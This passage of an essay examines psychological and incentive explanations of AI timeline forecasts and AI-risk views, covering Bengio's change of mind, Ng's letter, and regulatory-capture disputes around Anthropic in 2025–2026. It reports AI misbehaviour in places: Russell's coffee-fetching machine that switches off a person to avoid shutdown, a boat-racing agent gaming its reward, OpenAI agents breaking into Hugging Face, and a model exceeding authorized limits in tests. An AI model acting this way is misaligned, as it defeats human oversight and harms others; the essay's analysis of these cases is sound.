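| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The groups are tiny (the 13% is probably one person in eight), but they don't look the same, so the claim that experts are indistinguishable from non-experts is no longer supported. The lifetime test is unaffected because it never used the mislabeled column. The predicted dates are still widely spread, and there is still a cluster of predictions about 15 to 25 years ahead.

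A separate psychological explanation for that cluster is that forecasters choose a date near enough to make their work seem important but too distant to be proved wrong during their careers. If this were the reason, predictions would vary with age, because a 60-year-old could safely say 10 years while a 30-year-old would need to say 40. The predictions in this data don't vary with age.

### Early dates without wishful thinking

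In MIRI's database, AGI researchers' predicted dates for human-level AI were about two decades earlier than those of other AI researchers. Toby Walsh (2017) notes in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that participants at an AGI conference, the largest group in an earlier survey of 170 people, also tended to give earlier dates than the other respondents.

A selection effect can make AGI researchers' predictions of human-level AI earlier than other people's, even if none of the researchers are engaging in wishful thinking. Suppose 1,000 students know the same facts about AI, and half of them expect human-level AI in 20 years and half in 60. Working on AGI is more attractive to people who think it will succeed soon, so 100 of the first 500 go into it and only 20 of the other 500. As a result, 83% of AGI researchers expect human-level AI in 20 years, compared with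 50% of the original students, though nobody has changed their mind. The same process could explain why many researchers expect human-level AI within their own lifetimes, since people who think a problem will take 200 years tend to work on something else.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes this argument, but concedes that expertise could also explain the gap, since people who work on AGI might know something other researchers don't. The database can't settle this because it doesn't record what people thought before they chose their field.

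Selection also affects which opinions become public. AI Impacts compared the database of public statements with surveys of similar people and found that survey answers tended to be about a decade later. The comparison is rough, and the gap doesn't appear in every group. In one set of interviews, the median date was 2062 for AI researchers, compared with 2051 in public statements, and 2031 for AGI researchers, compared with 2033 in public statements.

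AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early dates are more likely to be published. People who expect AI in ten years are more worried or excited about it than people who expect it in a hundred, so they talk about it more. Publishers probably prefer surprising claims too. Even an honest attempt to collect predictions can favor early dates. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it and the others probably won't, so a collector will find only the five early dates. Similarly, Ray Kurzweil had bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 and Mitch Kapor had bet that none would, but the original database included only Kurzweil's side as a prediction.

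Surveys suffer less from this, because people who would never write a book about AI may still fill in a form.

### Age in later surveys

MIRI's database is now mainly of historical interest because its predictions date from 2012 or earlier, before most of the progress that has changed researchers' expectations. Later surveys have asked many more people the same question in the same words, though they mostly recorded respondents' years in the field rather than their age.

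Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Those who had started their PhDs longer ago gave slightly later dates, the opposite of what the strict law predicts, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Where researchers had studied made a much bigger difference. Those with first degrees from Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with first degrees from North America.

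*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that used years since the first degree as a stand-in for age and again found no significant link with predicted dates. Taken alone, the survey's averages would seem to fit Maes's pattern, in which researchers expect AI just in time to save their lives. Respondents had finished their first degrees in 2009 on average, so if they were 22 at the time, they would turn 80 in about 2067. Their combined forecast for human-level AI was 2060.

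AI Impacts had proposed a broader test of wishful thinking, which was to check whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. The survey's researchers included respondents' views of AI's long-run impact in their analysis, alongside age, region and other factors. These views didn't significantly predict the dates respondents gave, so the survey shows no sign that either hope or fear leads people to expect AI sooner. The only factor that clearly mattered was whether the question asked for a year or a probability. But the analysis covered only 289 people and could have missed a weak effect.

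Neither survey is ideal for testing the law, because most respondents were young. In 2016 the median career length was six years, and researchers who are decades from death may not think about it much when forecasting. A wish to be saved is also a hard way to explain why forecasts have since moved earlier. The combined forecast was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and 2042 by December 2024. Different people answered each time, but the dates when researchers expect to die can't have moved nineteen years earlier. The researchers were much more likely responding to progress in AI.

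### A number named in advance

Of the four tests for a psychological explanation, most accounts fail the one that requires predicting something not already known. The strict Maes-Garreau law passes it because it predicts the year each forecaster will name, which anyone can work out from the forecaster's date of birth. Maes and Kelly described the pattern before Armstrong and Sotala looked for it in a larger set of predictions, so the larger set could have contradicted the law, and for human-level AI it apparently did.

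Most explanations of researchers' views don't include a numerical prediction. To test the claim that fear leads researchers to predict early dates, for example, someone would have to specify beforehand how many years earlier frightened researchers' dates should be than those of calm researchers, and how to identify the frightened researchers without looking at their dates.

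## Yoshua Bengio's account of why he looked away from the risk

Most psychological explanations of views on AI risk are about other people, but Yoshua Bengio, one of the three Turing Award winners for deep learning, gave one about himself. He had known the arguments for about ten years before he became alarmed in early 2023, and he thinks he was slow partly because he wanted to feel good about his work. He can report thoughts that no one else could observe, but he has to rely on memory, and nobody else can check his reports.

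### The essay of August 2023

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), Bengio corrected a BBC headline that said he felt "lost" over his life's work. He had told the BBC that the subject was emotionally hard for people who had built their identity around doing something useful for society. He also wanted to understand why AI researchers, who are mostly rational and share humanist values, disagree so strongly about the risk.

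For most of his career, which began in 1986, Bengio treated AI as pure science. He gave little thought to harmful uses because AI was so far from human abilities. When industry took up deep learning in the 2010s, he began to think about its effects on society. He worked on the Montreal Declaration for responsible AI and favored rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, so he was clearly willing to consider some of AI's harms.

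He then read a draft of *Human Compatible* (2019) by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell argues that a very capable machine with a fixed goal will do great harm if people specify the goal incompletely, and that they can't specify it completely. Bengio understood the argument intellectually but "had not fully digested what it meant emotionally" for himself and his career. He kept believing that AI research was good on balance, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe.

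He also had reasons at the time: he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and that society would enjoy large benefits long before then. The systems in his own lab were too incompetent to feel threatening. He also thought that AI so far in the future would probably work differently from the systems of the time, which made it hard to design safety measures for it.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found some incoherent answers and took them as a sign that it was still far from deliberate reasoning. Within a month or two he was impressed by its command of language, and GPT-4 was visibly better at reasoning, although he thought its basic design had probably changed little. He had also spent over two years on a method that might supply the reasoning these systems lacked, so he had some private evidence that the gap could close. He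 moved his estimate for human-level AI to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. (In Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, also from 2023, the same range is a 95% interval and the old estimate is 20 to 100 years, so these numbers are rough.)

His worry grew over the winter and spring. He signed an open letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

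He turns to psychology only after that. Most people want to see themselves as good and their work as worthwhile, which gives them the energy to carry on. AI researchers find it painful to think that their work might end in catastrophe, so it is natural to brush the thought aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. Bengio told TIME that it was like learning "you've been actually building a bomb". He adds in the essay that biases are most likely still affecting his thinking, and he asks people with strong positions on either side, including himself, to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

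### New evidence or a removed barrier

Bengio's story contains two possible causes of his change of mind: ChatGPT and GPT-4 were new evidence that human-level AI might come soon, and a psychological barrier gave way. He mentioned both that autumn in Obsolete's interview *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*. He said that, like many people, he hadn't really wanted to look in uncomfortable places, but "the reality of GPT" had forced him to reassess.

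The evidence alone could explain why Bengio changed his mind. Russell's book had begun to persuade him that controlling advanced AI was hard, and ChatGPT persuaded him that there might be little time to learn how. He described combining these as "one plus one equals two". Someone who accepts only the first point can reasonably leave the problem to specialists, which is roughly what Bengio did in 2019. Other researchers' estimates moved in the same direction as his. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers' combined forecast for human-level AI was 13 years earlier than it had been a year before.

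The emotional barrier explains less well why Bengio changed his mind when he did. In an interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, recorded in April 2026, Bengio said that reason alone is too weak to overcome an emotion that pushes people the wrong way, so they need another emotion to counter it. For him, that was love of his children. But he presumably loved his children in 2019 too, and his grandson was born about a year before ChatGPT came out. Something else must therefore have changed around the end of 2022, and the evidence is the obvious candidate.

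Bengio's love for his family could still have made the evidence harder to ignore. But even the old estimate of 20 to 100 years meant that human-level AI might arrive when his grandson was in his early twenties. Bengio must have either thought that 20 years was enough time to solve the problem or not thought about it much.

Russell had answered the argument that advanced AI is too distant to worry about. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of his book, he imagines astronomers finding in 2019 that a large asteroid will hit Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to act, he argues, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take. Bengio had read a draft of the book, so he had probably seen this reply to the belief he now says he was "hiding behind". This is some evidence for a psychological barrier,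 but Bengio may instead have expected a solution to be easy. He told Obsolete that even five years earlier he might have said that people would just build AI to do what they want.

What he chose not to study is better evidence for the barrier. About a decade before the interview, his student David Krueger was very worried about AI risk, but Bengio didn't pay much attention. He had read some of the AI safety literature, but he read more only after he became concerned in 2023. Avoidance would explain this, but so would a lack of time, since scientists neglect most of the literature outside their own projects.

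We can't separate the two causes by the order of events, because the evidence arrived and the barrier gave way in the same few months. It would help to find people for whom only one of them changed. For example, a researcher who left AI in 2018 would have had less work to defend but no new evidence. An outsider who saw ChatGPT would have had the new evidence without an AI career to protect.

Joep Meindertsma comes close to being such an outsider. He founded PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, and his regular job involved writing databases. In a published dialogue, he discusses why people fail to take AI risk seriously with Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist whose clients include people working on AI safety. Meindertsma had thought about AI safety for seven years without really feeling scared. Then he saw GPT-4 and pictured how things could go wrong in his own life, and for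 about two months he cried every few days. Ivanov recalls something similar from Russia in early 2022, when he understood logically that a war might start but was shocked when it did. Neither man had a life's work at stake, so people can apparently accept an argument for years without reacting to it emotionally, even when it doesn't threaten their self-image.

### What Bengio wrote in 2019

People often misremember what they used to think, especially after a dramatic change of mind, and may give their earlier selves motives that make a better story. Bengio's memory can be partly checked against what he wrote about AI risk in October 2019.

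*Scientific American* had just published an article by Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador, who argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the online discussion that followed, including a toy problem from Russell. In it, a machine earns reward only by fetching coffee. A person might switch the machine off, and the machine has a button that switches off the person. The best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave the machine a goal of surviving.

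Bengio asked LeCun to respond to Russell and then summarized both sides. He wrote that it wasn't clear people could solve the problem of machines with the wrong goals, though it was reasonable to think they would. He found it hard to "completely deny" that AI might one day defeat attempts to give it safe objectives. He thought it wasn't too early to start thinking about this, but such machines were "not for tomorrow".

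His comments here don't sound like those of someone who couldn't face the idea. They support his later claim that he thought the danger was distant, but they fit less well with some of his other recollections, in which he seems to remember himself as more oblivious than he was. In the 2023 essay he says it never crossed his mind to question whether some knowledge could be dangerous, and in January 2026 he said he had started to understand the possibility of catastrophic risk roughly three years earlier (Goldman 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). But in 2019 he had worried that one greedy person might "unleash dangerous AIs in the world", and had added that this wouldn't even require superintelligence.

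The emphasis of his account has also shifted. In 2023 it was mostly about timelines and arguments. In the 2026 interview he asked himself why he hadn't paid more attention to loss of control, and answered, "you want to feel good about your work. That's it." Wiblin remembered that Bengio had called such worries "ridiculous" in *The New York Times* in 2019. Bengio thought he had probably meant the scenario in the *Terminator* films, with its time travel, but he wasn't certain.

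In his defense, the wish to feel good about his work was already in the 2023 essay, which he wrote only months after changing his mind. He also had little to gain by admitting that he had ignored a danger for the sake of his self-image. (Some people do find a repentant expert more convincing, so the admission wasn't entirely costless to doubt.)

A narrower version of his account fits the 2019 discussion better. Perhaps he could think about any harm from AI as long as the remedy didn't interfere with his own work. Rules against discrimination, a ban on autonomous weapons, and his 2019 suggestion of more research on teaching machines moral values all met that condition. Giving up his efforts to make AI more intelligent would not have. This is only a guess made after the fact, and it would need testing on other researchers.

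### Explaining other researchers' calm

Russell attributed his colleagues' calm about AI risk to loyalty to their field. He had heard AI researchers argue that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world, so superhuman AI is nothing to worry about. A major report by the AI100 project had said that superhuman robots were probably impossible. Russell found this as strange as leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. Because the report gave no evidence, he suspected tribalism, an instinct to "circle the wagons" against perceived attacks on AI.

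Russell spends most of the article answering skeptics' arguments, so he doesn't use psychology as a substitute for refuting them. But his evidence for tribalism is thin. The sentence he quotes from the report begins "Unlike in the movies", so it may only have been meant to dismiss a film plot, which is what Bengio thinks he was doing in 2019. Russell is much less patient with psychological explanations of alarm. When the computer scientist Oren Etzioni wrote that "our fearful minds fill in the details" about new technology, Russell called it a classic ad hominem argument.

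If tribalism leads researchers to defend their field against outsiders, they should be calmer in public than in private, but if they are protecting their self-image, they should be calm in private too. Surveys give some support to the first prediction. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute pointed out that 48% of researchers in a 2022 survey gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI, yet the field's public discussions didn't remotely reflect this.

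Bensinger himself attributes this gap to machine-learning researchers' assumption that things will go well and that nothing needs to change until there is overwhelming evidence otherwise. He thinks four habits contribute. Researchers make predictions that sound modest when they should be making cautious decisions. They wait for an unmistakable alarm. They treat future AI as more of what they already know, and they think of extinction abstractly, without the feelings they would have about a child's illness. To illustrate the first habit, he quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, on planning a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes half as many drivers as expected will come, but a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many.

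All four habits fit Bengio's story rather well. He found AI risk remote while it was abstract, changed his mind after a demonstration, and now thinks about it partly through his grandson. But a reader of Bensinger's essay offered a simpler explanation, which is that many researchers don't think abstract arguments can establish much without direct empirical data, and that a probability they give on a survey may not express a settled belief. This would explain why ChatGPT affected Bengio so much more than Russell's book did. It is an explanation based on what he counted as good evidence, and it doesn't assume that he wanted to feel good about his work.

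In their dialogue, Meindertsma and Ivanov rely more on emotion. Meindertsma thinks people resist an idea when accepting it would force them to change a lot else, especially their behavior. They readily believe that he will eat cornflakes tomorrow, but if they believed that AI threatens their lives, they ought to do something about it, and most can't see what to do. He says some people cope by denying the danger, others by deciding that it would be good for AI to replace humanity, and campaigners like him by taking action. This seems to cover nearly everybody, so calling a view a coping mechanism doesn't help show which view is right. Both men admit that concerned people have delusions too, and that two skeptics could probably have an equally interesting conversation about them.

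### If the danger isn't real

Bengio's claim that he looked away from the risk assumes that the risk was real. If AI turns out to be safe, his later fear is what needs a psychological explanation. On that reading, he sensibly judged in 2019 that a speculative argument deserved some research but no alarm. Then, four years later, a surprisingly fluent chatbot frightened him, and having a baby grandson made him unable to keep believing the reassuring arguments.

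Wiblin raised a similar problem with Bengio. He finds it frustrating and unpersuasive when opponents say that people like the two of them have read too much science fiction or want to believe their safety work is important. He doesn't expect skeptics to be any more persuaded by hearing that they want to feel good about their jobs. Bengio agreed that it was necessary to answer skeptics' arguments one by one. He said he had gone to people who thought AI would be fine, hoping they would reassure him, and they hadn't. He also said that "maybe you and I are wrong".

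Bengio's criticism of his earlier self partly answers the objection. It can be right even if AI isn't dangerous, as long as he fell short of his own standards, for instance by thinking that he couldn't rule out a catastrophe and never asking what this meant for his research. Wishful thinking is also an unlikely cause of his present belief, since he wrote in the FAQ that he would "really like to be convinced" there was no need to worry. But fear can distort judgment too, and he now has a public position to defend. He told 80,000 Hours that people who have said AI will be fine find it hard to back down because they want to feel good about what they said. Presumably this is also true of people who have warned of catastrophe.

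### Why LeCun didn't change his mind

LeCun helped invent the same technology as Bengio and shared the same prize. He probably wants to feel good about his work too, and he has seen the same chatbots. If ChatGPT overcame Bengio's wish to look away from the risk, why didn't it do the same for LeCun?

One answer is that LeCun is still looking away. Bengio allows for this when he says he doesn't know why a countering emotion works for some people and not for others. But if we can't use his account to predict who will change their mind, it doesn't explain much about why Bengio did and LeCun didn't.

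Bengio's and LeCun's arguments explain better than psychology why ChatGPT changed Bengio's mind but not LeCun's. In the 2019 debate, LeCun said that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. He argued that they could add safeguards as problems appeared, and that a specialized AI could defeat one that went wrong. He also said that until somebody had a visible path to autonomous machines with real intelligence, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". Bengio had relied mainly on the belief that such machines were far away, which ChatGPT undermined for him. LeCun considers current language models too limited to provide that path, and even if he didn't, he would still have his other arguments. GZERO Media similarly reports that the two differ over the timing of the risk and industry's ability to contain it, though Bengio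 says they agree that the risk is possible.

Geoffrey Hinton, the third prizewinner, did become alarmed. According to TIME, Bengio said he and Hinton had reached much the same conclusion without talking to each other. Three people are too few to establish what kind of person changes their mind, and their different employers may also matter.

### Bengio on motives in 2025 and 2026

Bengio now applies his explanation to people at AI companies. He told Goldman that many leaders of the major labs share his concerns, but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good. He thinks competition pushes them to see their own work as inherently beneficial. He said that people keep themselves from even having thoughts that would threaten their self-image, and that he had experienced his own research in this way. He gives more weight to money when he explains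 what companies build. At Davos in 2025, he said they were investing in AI agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck".

Bengio rejects money as the explanation for his own earlier calm. This is plausible, since he stayed at a university when industry would have paid him much more. He told 80,000 Hours that many of his students seem to agree that AI is dangerous, but they worry about their careers and want a good salary. In their case, money affects what they work on, even though it hasn't stopped them from seeing the danger.

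His outlook has changed again since 2023, when he was "desperate" because he had no idea how to solve the problem. By January 2026 his optimism had risen "by a big margin". He credited his research at LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in 2025 to develop "Scientist AI", a system that would make honest predictions and have no goals of its own. He told Goldman he was very confident it was possible to build AI without hidden goals.

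If a wish to feel good about his work once made Bengio too calm about AI, it could now make him too hopeful about LawZero's solution. He admits that his optimism is uncommon among people who focus on catastrophic risks. The same wish could also give him a reason to keep believing in the danger, since LawZero's work would matter less without that danger and some of its funders specialize in existential risk. None of this counts against the technical case for Scientist AI, which other researchers can examine.

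## Andrew Ng's account of why people warn about AI

Andrew Ng has used psychology to explain why other people are alarmed about AI, whereas Bengio used it to explain why he himself had been calm. Ng thinks the danger of extinction is closer to science fiction than to science. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in his newsletter The Batch, he asked why some people who know a lot about AI still warn that it could wipe out humanity. Part of his answer was that some of them gain by saying so. Others have since made the same accusation against particular companies, above all Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. What the companies did in 2026 is a partial test of that accusation.

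### The Halloween letter

Ng sent the letter on October 30, 2024, in a special issue about fears of AI. He listed five incentives. Companies that train large models have pushed governments to regulate their competitors, including those that release open models, which anyone can download and run. A few entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers to interest investors, on the reasoning that a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. Frightening claims also attract attention easily. They let a company present itself as a savior by promising that its AI, unlike its rivals', will be safe, and legislators can do the same with new laws. Finally, anyone who persuades lawmakers to regulate AI can sell companies help following the rules.

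Ng gave a specific example only for the last of these, saying that a prominent backer of SB 1047 had a conflict of interest. The California bill, which the governor had vetoed that autumn, would have made developers of the most expensive models liable for some of the harm they caused. In the e-mailed version of his letter in The Batch (2024), Ng called the conflict "undisclosed", a word missing from the web version.

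The five incentives would lead people to give different warnings. An entrepreneur looking for investors would say that AI is enormously powerful but that his company can control it. A company that wants strict rules would say that the industry can't be trusted to control AI without them. Someone who sells compliance services just needs a complicated law, on any subject. So evidence for one of these motives isn't evidence for the others.

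Ng also described how people become more alarmist over time. He had seen people make mild statements about the dangers of AI, get some attention or praise, and then make stronger ones. After a few rounds of this, he thinks, some keep going because they feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have already said, a tendency psychologists call commitment and consistency bias.

Neither process requires anyone to lie, which makes this part of the letter more plausible than the list of incentives, but also harder to test. Someone who becomes more alarmed each year might be responding to praise or to the progress of AI. If praise is the cause, people whose early warnings attracted attention should have become much more alarmist than people whose early warnings nobody noticed, but Ng offers only his own observations. The wish to stay consistent should also affect skeptics, including Ng, who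 has publicly criticized fears of extinction since at least 2023.

To his credit, Ng looked at the arguments first. In The Batch (2023), he described seeking out people who worried about extinction and asking them how it could happen. They mentioned terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon, or an AI system inadvertently driving humans to extinction. He found these answers too vague to assess, and turned to psychology only a year later. This order matches C. S. Lewis's advice to find an error before explaining why someone made it. But Ng's explanation is only as good as his earlier judgment of the arguments. A reader who finds the arguments for AI risk convincing will see much less that needs explaining.

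Ng ends the letter by warning against applying his account to individuals. He writes that "the motivations that underlie any specific person's actions are hard to guess", so he prefers to argue about whether a policy would do harm, for instance by stifling open models. He also encourages people to be open about their own motives, and says that he strongly supports open source and the AI community. He does not mention that he co-founded Coursera, which sells online courses, and DeepLearning.AI, which teaches people to use AI and publishes The Batch. Both companies would probably suffer if the public turned against AI.

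Ng has since made a narrower accusation. According to The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026), he said in an interview that a handful of large AI companies were exaggerating the risks to get regulation that would protect their position.

### Sacks, Clark and regulatory capture

Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In September 2026 President Trump asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* answered by citing the economist George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), which argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. On this view, a company that asks for regulation expects to benefit from it.

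David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025. He was responding to *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a talk that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had just published. Clark (2025) said he was "deeply afraid" and compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes are usually clothes on a chair, but this time they are real creatures. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

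Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In his talk, Clark had given reasons for his fear that don't depend on trusting him. For example, when he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, were at OpenAI in 2016, researchers there had trained a program to play a boat-racing game. It learned to score more points by circling in the middle of the course and hitting the same target, repeatedly setting itself on fire and never finishing the race. The example shows that a machine can pursue a badly chosen goal in ways its designers didn't expect. This behavior is far from a catastrophe, which is an objection to Clark's argument, but his motives have no bearing on that objection.

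Other parts of the talk fit either reading. Clark urged the public to force AI companies to share economic data and publish details of misbehaving systems, which would burden his own company. He also said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". Someone who already suspected a strategy would probably take this as a description of it.

Amodei (2025) gave a fuller reply a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

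This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted to hurt startups, but a weaker one to Ng's version, which includes companies that release open models, because some of those are far too large for the exemption. Anthropic also had to change little to comply, since the law requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and Anthropic already did so. But having to publish a document would hardly drive a competitor out of business. People can settle most of these questions by reading the law, which is how Ng recommends judging policies.

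In August 2026, Sacks repeated the accusation of regulatory capture, and the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and encouraging opposition to data centers (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Amodei answered that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. He thought the public distrusted AI mainly because the industry hadn't yet kept its promises, such as curing cancer.

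Baker's complaint makes Sacks's harder to defend. Anthropic needs data centers as much as anyone, so if the warnings make data centers harder to build, they cost Anthropic money. Both men could still be right if Anthropic expects to gain more from regulation than it loses from public hostility, but neither estimated either amount.

Sacks's critics can question his motives in the same way. In *New AI battle* (2025), Axios noted that he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy parts of the technology industry, and asked whether this made his accusation hypocritical. It also asked whether Anthropic was hypocritical to talk about fear while raising and spending billions to advance AI.

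### LeCun's two explanations of Amodei

LeCun thinks Anthropic's position is worse than hypocritical. When asked in 2025 whether Amodei was a "doomer", he replied that Amodei was one but kept working on human-level AI anyway. According to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*, he saw only two possible explanations: either Amodei was "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt", or he had a "huge superiority complex" and believed only he was enlightened enough to be trusted with AI.

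Another possibility is that Amodei thinks other people will build dangerous AI whatever he does, and that the outcome depends on how carefully the leading companies work. He says roughly this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he writes that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build ..." and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. The belief is convenient for someone who runs an AI company, and it may be wrong, but a person can hold it without being corrupt or thinking himself uniquely enlightened. Amodei told Fortune (2025) that it was an "outrageous lie" to say he wanted to control the whole industry because only he could build AI safely.

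Amodei also mentions that he was working on the risks of AI by 2016, referring to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper he wrote with colleagues that year. This is useful evidence because Anthropic, which supposedly explains his concern, wasn't founded until years later. But the paper was mostly about accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase, so it doesn't show that he was already worried about extinction.

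LeCun brought up regulatory capture in November 2025, after Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to carry out a cyberattack with very little human help. When Senator Chris Murphy called for regulation, LeCun told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* quotes him as saying that the studies were dubious and meant to get open models regulated out of existence. LeCun was still at Meta, which had released some of the most widely used open models, so he too had an interest in the outcome.

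Security specialists made a more useful criticism of the same report. One of them complained in The Stack that Anthropic hadn't given defenders a single technical clue they could use to recognize the attack on their own systems. Anyone can check that by reading the report, and the omission is a fault whether or not Anthropic was trying to influence the Senate.

By May 2026 LeCun had founded his own company, AMI Labs. Capacity's *'Don't listen to CEOs'* (2026) reports that he told people not to listen to AI chief executives because they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". He was talking about Amodei's forecasts of job losses, but the same point would apply to forecasts of catastrophe. It also applies to LeCun, whose company will do better if investors believe that today's language models are a dead end.

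### Does fear sell?

Ng's second incentive exists only if frightening people about AI helps to sell it. In July 2026, just after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, some people applied this idea to OpenAI and called the attack a marketing stunt. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called this ridiculous, since OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for several days and ended up dealing with the police. The author, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, took more seriously the idea that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' capability, but he doubted that the benefit could outweigh the harm. That seems right for customers, who presumably don't want to buy software that attacks other companies, though investors might see it differently.

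Anthropic has kept growing despite its warnings. Its revenue was running at $7 billion a year in October 2025 and reportedly at $65 billion by August 2026. But Kahn attributes the growth partly to demand for its coding tools, which companies might buy regardless of their views on extinction risk.

Other people think fear is bad for business. In *Is the AI Doom Fever Breaking?*, the computer scientist Newport (2026) argued on his podcast in May that apocalyptic talk had hurt AI companies and that their leaders were backing away from it, partly because they were preparing to sell shares to the public. If so, the leaders should have toned down their warnings as the sales approached. But on September 12, about two months before Anthropic's sale, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called on the whole industry to slow down.

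The essay could have cost Anthropic money. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* described speculation that the banks organizing the sale might lower their target price or postpone the sale. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares that year because of everything happening with safety. He probably gave up nothing by saying this, because OpenAI had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready before 2027.

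Before the essay, one incentive explanation implied that Amodei would keep warning because fear attracts investors, and another implied that he would stop because fear puts them off. One of the two would fit whatever he did. Newport had at least chosen one in advance, but he was wrong about Amodei.

### What the companies did in 2026

The companies' actions should be better evidence of their motives than their statements, because delaying a product is harder than making a statement. If the warnings are purely a strategy, we should expect the companies to avoid precautions that put them at a disadvantage to their rivals, except where a danger would hurt their own business. If the companies sincerely believe the warnings, we should expect them to sometimes take such precautions voluntarily.

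OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and kept some of its largest training runs on hold for longer. It did so partly because its unreleased Astra model posed a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own safety rules, Kahn reports. In September it again paused training of its most capable models, according to the Associated Press. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in tests. Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments (the simulated tasks its models practice on) for several weeks. Its models had been involved in similar but less serious incidents, which Amodei attributed partly to poor filtering of faulty environments, according to Infobae's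 *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

Other decisions look more self-interested. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, presents changes like this as hypocrisy before a share sale that valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion.

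In the September essay, Amodei also asked for measures that would restrain Anthropic's competitors. He proposed that leading companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments eventually negotiate with China. Infobae noted that Anthropic had committed only to the first step, and that any actual slowdown always depended on others.

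Amodei revealed on November 30 that Anthropic had gone further on its own. It had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic had also stopped using it for research on future models during its first 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

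The table compares what each explanation would have led someone to expect.

| Action in 2026 | If the warnings are a strategy | If the warnings are sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (February) | Expected once the pledge might cost money | Expected only if Anthropic thinks pausing alone achieves little |
| OpenAI pauses training after the attack (summer) | Expected, to avoid another attack and lawsuits | Expected |
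| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments (August) | Expected, since faulty training makes worse products | Expected |
| Amodei asks for limits on the whole industry (September) | Expected, since limits restrain rivals | Expected, since rivals might otherwise continue |
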